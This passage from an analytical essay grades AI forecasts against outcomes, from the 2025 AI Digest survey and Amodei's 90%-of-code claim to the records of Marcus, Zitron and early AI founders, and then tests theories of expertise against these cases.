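Their dates have also moved a good deal. One milestone they forecast is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. It is good for forecasters to revise often, but a reader who adopted his date in January would have been using one nearly two years later than the date he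 held in August.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Five people wrote AI 2027. A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, covered many more people in the community. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

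Survey respondents predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
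| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, much better than those superforecasters gave for MATH and MMLU three years earlier. The respondents expected large jumps. They were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one, and too low on two, so they didn't show the consistent bias of the earlier tournaments.

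Respondents who answered late also had new information. OpenAI announced o3 in December, while the survey was open, and the organisers' best guess at its FrontierMath score, after allowing for cost, was 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 that respondents had given before the announcement. Late answers therefore contributed a lot to the accurate 40% forecast. The survey's materials misled respondents about Cybench, because the organisers knew only of a 35% score when a government institute had measured 45%.

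Respondents did worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey was a few months out of date, which explains part of the gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

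Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch counts all three as having happened, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to tell much about the respondents' forecasting skill.

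Epoch also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found them about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A good record on benchmark forecasts doesn't show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive, because two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades if one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide to real work. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

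AI Digest has since opened a 2026 edition, but most of its questions presumably can't resolve until the year ends. Cotra, who came third among the 421, published her own forecasts in January 2026. She expected METR's time horizon at 50% success to reach 24 hours by December, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, although the new estimate was compatible with anything from 5 to 66 hours. She had also thought it unlikely that AI would produce a paper fit for a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) revisited that forecast in August and found the outcome ambiguous, less than a month before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out.

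### Whether the community has earned trust

Matthews makes the best-known case for giving these forecasters more weight. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and afterwards wrote that he worried speculation about AI would distract them from global poverty. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would have been preparing for it. He has since concluded that they are poor at predicting this kind of change, so he trusts the people who were predicting it over a decade ago "much, much more".

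His evidence includes short-range forecasts as well as the general vision. Cotra and Peter Wildeford, another forecaster from these circles, came third and fourteenth in the AI Digest survey. Both already had good reputations, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for unknowns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Many people thought him wildly optimistic, but the actual figure will be higher.

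Matthews has a stake in the question, since he now works for the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, that employed Cotra when she wrote her report. But his conclusion is modest. He still doubts, for example, that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, and says only that he would no longer dismiss such a forecast without hearing the argument.

One reason for caution is that the community grades its own forecasts. AI 2027 was scored by its own team, Lifland helped run the AI Digest survey, and the main outside check on "What 2026 Looks Like" came from the forum where people most admired it. These graders have been open about their mistakes, and anyone can check a benchmark score or a revenue figure. The greater risk is in choices that are harder to check, such as which predictions to keep and how to average them. Those choices alone moved the pace of AI 2027 from 65% to 84%.

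Shared assumptions are a more serious problem, because agreement among people who reason from the same model adds little to what one of them would have said alone. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection to the November update in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from automating AI research to outperforming experts at everything is one more research milestone. People who expect slow progress usually dispute that step. They think AI will need data from the outside world that it can't gather quickly, and METR's report on Anthropic has no bearing on whether they are right.

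Tadepalli also doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. The company's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep current AI instead of an older model. He calculates that those answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He had endorsed METR's findings a few weeks earlier, so he did not oppose them from the start.

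Forecasters in the community disagree with each other, which weakens the charge of groupthink but makes the advice to trust them harder to follow. In the August 2026 timeline update, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland all used the same model, and each gave a date by which they were 90% sure that an automated coder would exist if development went as fast as technically possible. Kokotajlo's date was April 2030, Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070.

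Matthews himself cites the Extropians as a case of speculative forecasting "going badly wrong", drawing on the writer Maxwell Tabarrok's review of their predictions. The Extropians were a movement of the 1980s and 1990s whose members hoped that technology would defeat ageing and vastly expand human abilities, and several people who later shaped the debate on AI risk took part in their discussions. The Extropians reasoned boldly about technologies that did not yet exist, much as the people Matthews met in 2015 did, so boldness alone can't explain the later success. Kokotajlo and the survey's respondents could extrapolate from years of measurements of AI systems, which the Extropians mostly lacked. The later forecasters did worst on subjects such as Chinese politics and public opinion, where they had no comparable trend to extend.

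## Famous researchers, company leaders and critics

When Kokotajlo wrote his story about 2026, hardly anyone outside the AI safety community had heard of him. Most people get their AI forecasts from someone famous, such as a prize-winning scientist, the head of a company or a critic with a large audience. Fame works as a credential because journalists repeat predictions from people whose names they recognise. Famous people have made forecasts about AI with specific dates since 1957, and their jobs are a better guide than their prizes to the direction of their errors.

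### The founders of AI, 1957 to 1973

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced this and other early predictions to their original sources and found that some of the best-known quotations are misleading. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but he was discussing which jobs people would keep for economic reasons, including operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and some kinds of problem-solving. His date was still far too early. On manual work, though, he judged the order of automation better than the researchers surveyed in 2023, who expected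 machines to wire houses before they solved famous mathematics problems.

In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is the most extravagant quotation from the period, and it may have been invented. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the quotes were imaginary or out of context. A fair record of Minsky's forecasts should leave this one out but include his 1967 statement that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

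Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% expected it to take more than 50. Muehlhauser adds that most early papers contained nothing about the pace of progress, perhaps because sceptics had less reason to write about it.

He found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades. The early promises had visibly failed, and Britain had ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The collection of published forecasts he studied contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and Moravec made two of them. The collection may have gaps because people from one social circle assembled it, but it suggests that many experts reacted to the failed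 dates by no longer giving any. Moravec was an exception, and his dates have held up comparatively well.

The best-known critic of AI's founders was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in a 1965 report for RAND that the methods of the day would not lead to intelligent machines. Muehlhauser had expected a weak argument from a specialist in continental philosophy, but after reading it he judged the report largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and some who did had misrepresented it.

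### Hinton's advice on training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them by about 2021. A doctor who entered the specialty that year would have qualified in about 2021, so the advice made sense if the forecast was right.

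The number of American radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades well-known predictions. There is now a shortage of radiologists, and researchers expect it to persist even though they project that the supply will grow by about another quarter by 2055.

The site marks Hinton's forecast as a miss on this evidence, but the headcount is mainly evidence against his advice. He had predicted that software would do better than radiologists. A program could read scans more accurately than a doctor without reducing the demand for doctors, because radiologists also carry out procedures, advise colleagues and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton was an expert on deep learning but not on hospitals, and his advice depended on knowledge of both.

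### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

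The first deadline therefore ran out in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code. On that reading he was far off, since AI was writing only about 20–40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

A more generous reading limits the forecast to code at Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research scored that version about seven months after the speech. Anthropic later published its own figures, reported in iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) and Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

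| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Under 10% | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50%, with 90% on some teams | Redwood Research's estimate |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale |

Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after a forecast that it would take three to six. Redwood Research had guessed 9 to 15 months, which may also have been slightly early. As Montoro points out, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", so the company's last two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

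In a Redwood Research post, the writer interprets Amodei's original forecast as giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. The writer had expected a miss, and estimates that the outcome provided a little over one bit of evidence, or a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. Amodei was wrong, but one miss at that level of confidence should only moderately change how much readers trust his forecasts.

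The share of code is also a poor measure of how much AI helps. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, so the share can rise much faster than useful output. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). But Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7.

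### Private information and commercial interest

Two other leaders made forecasts for 2025 that AI Forecast Ledger marks as misses. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year. In January 2026 the best model METR had measured still failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This miss is less certain, because "join the workforce" has no agreed test and programmers were already giving agents a good deal of their work. The site had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, and it collects the loudest ones, so the four misses among them are weak evidence of how often leaders are wrong in general.

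Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were almost the only group who had expected too much, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that events they predicted in six months took six to 18. Amodei's earlier forecast barely fits, at the slow end. Todd derived the rule from the same period it describes, so it still needs testing on new forecasts. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI might handle most software engineering within six to twelve months (Fortune, 2026). Todd's rule turns that into any date from July 2026 to January 2029, a range too wide to be much use.

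Even so, a leader's error of this kind is small next to the surveyed researchers' miss of nearly three decades on famous mathematics problems.

Company leaders have an advantage over other forecasters because they see the results of unreleased models. Amodei has long had this advantage. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group at OpenAI had measured scaling trends when a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the trends would continue at costs of up to $10 billion. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Europa Press reports that the company based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, which outsiders cannot examine.

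Company leaders also have a reason to exaggerate. A company that seems close to a breakthrough can raise more money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised version of its prospectus, is meant to sell shares. In it, Anthropic presented faster progress as a safety risk, but a buyer of shares might well read it as a promise.

Exaggeration is easier to tell from honest error in statements about the present, where leaders know the facts, than in forecasts. In autumn 2025, Amodei said in an interview that his 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research estimated that about half of the code merged into shared codebases across the company was written by AI. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer,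 put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune. Anthropic's official figure for May was over 80%.

Both informal claims were higher than the careful figures, which suited the company. Some of the gap may come from counting different things, since Redwood Research thinks the share in autumn 2025 would have been nearer 90% if it included scripts that someone ran once and threw away. But a reader has good reason to trust a precise figure in an official document over a remark in an interview, because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus.

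Amodei is fairly relaxed about his own record. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", although he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. A margin of a year or two is modest for a forecast about the 2020s as a whole, but it is wide enough to cover almost any miss in a forecast of three to six months.

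### Marcus's dated predictions

Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but he gave no date. He was more specific in the spring of 2025 in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, where he went through Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast and said which parts he doubted.

Marcus was right about the scenario's first deadline. In the scenario, the leading company has an AI by late 2025 that is great at helping with AI research. Marcus thought there was only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advanced AI research by the end of that year. Agents were writing a lot of code by then, but they still needed close supervision, and Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Marcus also claims to have been right about an earlier case. In 2018 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that Google Duplex, a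 system for making phone calls on a user's behalf, would live up to its publicity, and seven years later it still hadn't fully done so.

His next prediction was wrong. He thought it far more likely that such agents would remain in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase "for years". Within about 16 months, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code and OpenAI's agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He also doubted that artificial general intelligence would arrive within three years, a forecast that remains open until 2028.

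Marcus also tried to put a number on the darkest version of the scenario, in which AI has replaced humanity by 2035. He supposed that it required eight unlikely steps, gave each a 5% chance and multiplied:

0.05^8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-11

He concluded that an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him. The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, as he said he was assuming for simplicity, and they clearly aren't. Very fast progress in AI would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such progress, and that each step then has a 90% chance. The chance of all eight is at least

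0.05 × 0.9^8 ≈ 0.02

Each step can still have a 5% chance overall, but the combined probability is about 500 million times higher than Marcus's. He was right that a detailed story is unlikely to come true in full. But his figure depends far more on his assumption that the steps are independent than on anything he knew about AI.

### The exchange between Schmidt and Marcus

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, made a forecast about AI in mathematics that Marcus called "pure fantasy". The Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months after the exchange, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd now names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted this progress.

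Marcus gave no probability, but "pure fantasy" can hardly mean more than a few per cent. If it meant 2%, and Schmidt's forecast amounted to 60%, the likelihood ratio is 30 to 1 in Schmidt's favour. Both probabilities are guesses, and one correct forecast is little evidence about the rest of Schmidt's record. But it is a reason not to dismiss a forecast merely because the forecaster has money at stake.

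Marcus had less excuse than most for this miss. In his critique that spring, he had explained that mathematics suits AI because companies can generate endless practice problems and check the answers automatically, and he wrote that the resulting gains had been considerable. He argued from this that progress would not spread to subjects without checkable answers, such as the effects of a tariff, but he apparently did not ask how far it might go in mathematics.

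### Zitron's record

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is among the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found that nearly all of those that could be scored were wrong.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
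| Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | Revenue rose 15% and 17% in 2025 |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini model is absurd | Gemini had 750 million by the end of the year |
| Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |
| AI can't get past its 2024 level, because it will keep making things up as often | Models improved greatly, above all in programming and mathematics |

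Zitron was also extremely confident. He said Google's chief executive should lose his job over the Gemini target. Forecasts made with that much confidence should almost never be wrong.

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read the posts it linked to, so the predictions are not a random sample. Luu is openly scornful of Zitron and expects the review to contain several errors. The revenue figures are easy to check, however, and they contradict Zitron. Zitron's larger claim, that the AI companies will eventually collapse, remains open.

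Critics have commercial interests too. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". A critic who earns a living from an audience that dislikes AI stands to lose income by reporting that it has improved. This pushes the critic to forecast slow progress, just as selling shares pushes a company leader to forecast fast progress.

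### Statements too vague or too safe to score

Simon said in 1957 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", which could mean any date. Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. They had not when he died in 2016, but because he said "may", his statement was not false. Marcus wrote that some events in AI 2027 "might never happen". Zitron has said that progress towards artificial general intelligence will never happen, a claim that such progress would refute but no outcome could confirm.

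After several of his predictions failed, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found that he made fewer dated predictions after that.

Other statements can be scored but contain almost no information. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that the breakthroughs needed would take "five to 500 years". Zitron predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. One of his opponents had counted this as a failed prediction of collapse. Luu left it out because a company whose costs exceed its revenue has to do one or the other.

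Including truisms can make a poor forecaster's score look good. Suppose a critic makes ten bold predictions, the kind people quote, at 99% confidence and all ten fail, for a Brier score of 0.98. If the critic adds 90 truisms at 99.99% and they all come true, the score improves to about 0.10.

Amodei has made a better kind of forecast. In the speech about code, he said he was 70 or 80% confident that within two to four years AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do any job a person can do remotely. The wording leaves some room for argument, but the forecast has a probability and a final deadline of March 2029.

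### What fame predicted

Fame was a poor guide to accuracy. In the 1960s Dreyfus forecast better than the founders he criticised. In 2025 and 2026 the company leaders' forecasts were early, but much closer than Zitron's, and closer than Marcus's on mathematics. Luu had earlier reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, most of whom expected rapid technological change, and found them generally wrong. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil, the best known of these futurists, credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and put it at 7%.

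A reader could have guessed the likely direction of each person's error from what they did for a living. People who were building AI, from Simon to Musk, tended to name dates that were too early. Since 2022, people known for criticising AI have mostly expected too little of it.

Scientific prizes were no guide to whose forecasts deserved weight. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, but Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists sooner than it did, and LeCun underestimated language models.

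## What theories of expertise predict, tested on these cases

Degrees, posts and prizes reflect what other people in a field think of someone. Psychologists often choose experts to study in a similar way, by asking colleagues who is good. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler contrast this with a stricter standard, repeatable superior performance. By that standard, a machine learning researcher can be an expert at training models without being an expert at forecasting what they will do. Most of the main theories about when such gaps arise were published before the forecasts in the five records were made. The theories gave readers good reason not to rely on credentials, but they didn't predict whether experts would expect progress too early or too late.

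### When practice produces skill

By the early 1990s, studies of decision-making had found that experts' judgements were full of biases, while cognitive scientists had found experts better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups of researchers were right about the experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists had studied experts with a stable subject, such as physicists. Shanteau concluded that competence depends on a suitable task as well as the expert's knowledge, mental skills, strategies and temperament.

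Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well in the studies he reviewed. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others poorly.

AI researchers probably belong on both lists too. Here is how two of their tasks compare on some of the features that help experts.

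| Feature that helps experts | Raising a model's benchmark score | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Within hours or weeks | None until it arrives |
| Repetition | Many similar experiments | One event |
| A stable subject | The test stays the same | Methods and budgets keep changing |
| Agreement among experts | Everyone can read the score | Estimates differ by decades |
| Tolerance of errors | Yes | Yes |

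In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied a longer list of this kind to forecasts of human-level AI. The only clear advantage they found was that people expect such forecasts to contain errors.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the subject contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was excellent, so they expected to disagree, but they both accepted these two conditions. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a newborn baby has an infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. Stock traders can't develop a similar skill, because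 any public sign that a share was about to rise would already have raised its price. Traders may feel just as sure as nurses, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

These two conditions fit the dispute over scaling fairly well. OpenAI's researchers had watched loss fall along a smooth curve in repeated experiments, and they were early to believe in scaling. Most of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 worked at universities, where few could get that practice.

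Practice can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself. The programmers in METR's trial had a milder version of this problem. They saw how long each task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it, and they continued to believe that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

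Kahneman and Klein also describe what people do when they lack the skill to answer a question. When told that a student called Julie could read fluently at four, most people guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. They answer an easier question and convert the answer to the scale they were given. This closely resembles Alexander's idea that the AI Impacts respondents turned a sense of difficulty into a number of years.

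### Specialists and people with one big idea

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about the basic course of the Cold War. Tetlock began collecting forecasts that he could later check, and for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he gathered more than 80,000 from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Harford's summary is that the specialists were barely more accurate than chimps throwing darts. On long-range political questions, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

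In Tetlock's research, how experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials did. He used Isaiah Berlin's labels, "hedgehogs" for experts who explain most events with one big theory and "foxes" for those who draw on many theories and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities.

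Tetlock's main result fits the 2022 survey well, but not that year's forecasting tournament, where domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI. His contrast between hedgehogs and foxes is even harder to apply. Sutton and Sutskever look like hedgehogs, since they explained progress in AI mostly by computing power, and they were largely right. A fox in 2020 would have combined their argument with others from linguistics, the history of failed promises and the cost of large models, and would probably have been too cautious, expecting only moderate progress. But Marcus and Zitron look like hedgehogs too, with the opposite big idea. A style of thinking that does badly on average can still be right in a particular dispute, and a reader can't use Tetlock's labels to decide which hedgehog to believe.

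Kahneman and Klein argue that the experts failed because history is too complex for long-range political forecasting to be possible. As an example, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been born female. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay suggests that this argument applies only partly to AI, since his technical forecasts held up much better than his political ones.

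He made the technical forecasts with hardly any feedback on earlier ones of the same kind. Kahneman and Klein's theory doesn't rule this out, because it is about intuition, and extending a measured trend is arithmetic. They describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and the models nearly always did better than the clinicians they were based on, because formulas are more consistent than people.

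### Ninety-five published dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala tested these ideas on AI forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually one the person had named or the middle of a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions by experts, who included software developers as well as AI researchers, with the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

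In the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied, the experts' dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected it in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen older predictions whose dates had passed without human-level AI showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had added nothing detectable to the predictions. They also tested and rejected a popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

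The comparison shows that experts and non-experts predicted similar waits, but not that they were equally accurate. If one person predicted a wait of twenty years in 1970 and another did so in 2010, the waits would be identical, but the second forecast would be far better. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that the experts could still have been more accurate.

Grouping all the experts together probably hid differences between them. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* splits the people who made predictions after 2000 into four groups. The median date was 2033 for artificial general intelligence researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though the last two groups had only six people each. Public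 predictions were also about a decade earlier than the answers similar people gave in surveys, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

The researchers who were trying to build general AI may have known more than their colleagues, or they may have been optimists. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* explains how a field can become biased even if nobody in it is. Suppose that people's honest guesses are spread evenly between 10 and 100 years, and that only those who guess less than 40 enter the field. The median guess in the field will be 25 years, although the median among everyone is 55. A third possibility is that people underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* finds that the data fit all three explanations about equally well. Progress since then makes 2033 look better than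 2051, but it doesn't show whether the people who said 2033 had knowledge or a lucky bias.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", progress from hard work and money, from "insight", progress from new ideas. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well and insight hardly at all. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone would begin to estimate when that would happen. Fourteen years later Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams reported. Such models had become good at mathematics partly because companies had spent so much on computing power, so spending had produced some of what looked like insight.

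They therefore criticised forecasts that went straight from faster computers to human-level AI without showing that no new ideas were needed. The criticism was sensible, and AI did need some new methods. But it would have led a reader to discount Moravec, who argued this way and whose dates have held up better than most.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Someone without technical knowledge can either try to settle the question alone or try to judge the people who disagree about it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took the second approach. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence:

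- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each
- credentials and other experts' assessments
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends a very similar list to policymakers, so the list has had some practical use.

Most of the advice from theories of expertise would have failed a reader who wanted to forecast AI in 2022. Goldman suggests that a layperson can learn something from a debate if one side keeps answering objections that the other can't. Marcus could point to many embarrassing mistakes by GPT-3, and the believers in scaling could often answer only that a larger model would do better, which was mostly right but which nobody could confirm yet.

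Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems to, as Goldman shows with Bayes' rule. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both accept it. The likelihood ratio from their agreement is

[P(X accepts | H true) / P(X accepts | H false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, H true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, H false)]

Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 2. If Y is equally reliable and reaches a view independently, the ratio for claims they both accept is 4. If Y always copies X, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 2. It also stays at 2 if Y copies X only half the time, as long as Y is no more likely to copy X on true claims than on false ones. The 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey read many of the same papers and met at the same conferences, so their answers were far from 2,778 independent opinions. In 2022 a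 reader might also have miscounted how many experts held a view, because language researchers themselves badly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling.

Credentials have the same weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that the examiners were satisfied with someone's research, but examiners rarely test whether a candidate can forecast.

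Considering the experts' interests would have led readers to trust worse forecasts. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who learned from this to distrust anyone with money at stake would have ignored company leaders, whose dates were too early by months or a few years, and trusted academics, whose dates for famous mathematics problems were too late by decades.

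Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can check them. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Forecasts about AI can eventually be checked in the same way. In 2021, however, few people had a record of forecasting AI, and superforecasters' excellent records on geopolitics turned out to be a poor substitute.

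### Questions that belong to several fields

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then told the public that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in another field without the evidence or skills it requires. Hinton's advice about radiologists fits this description well, since it depended on how hospitals work, which was outside his field.

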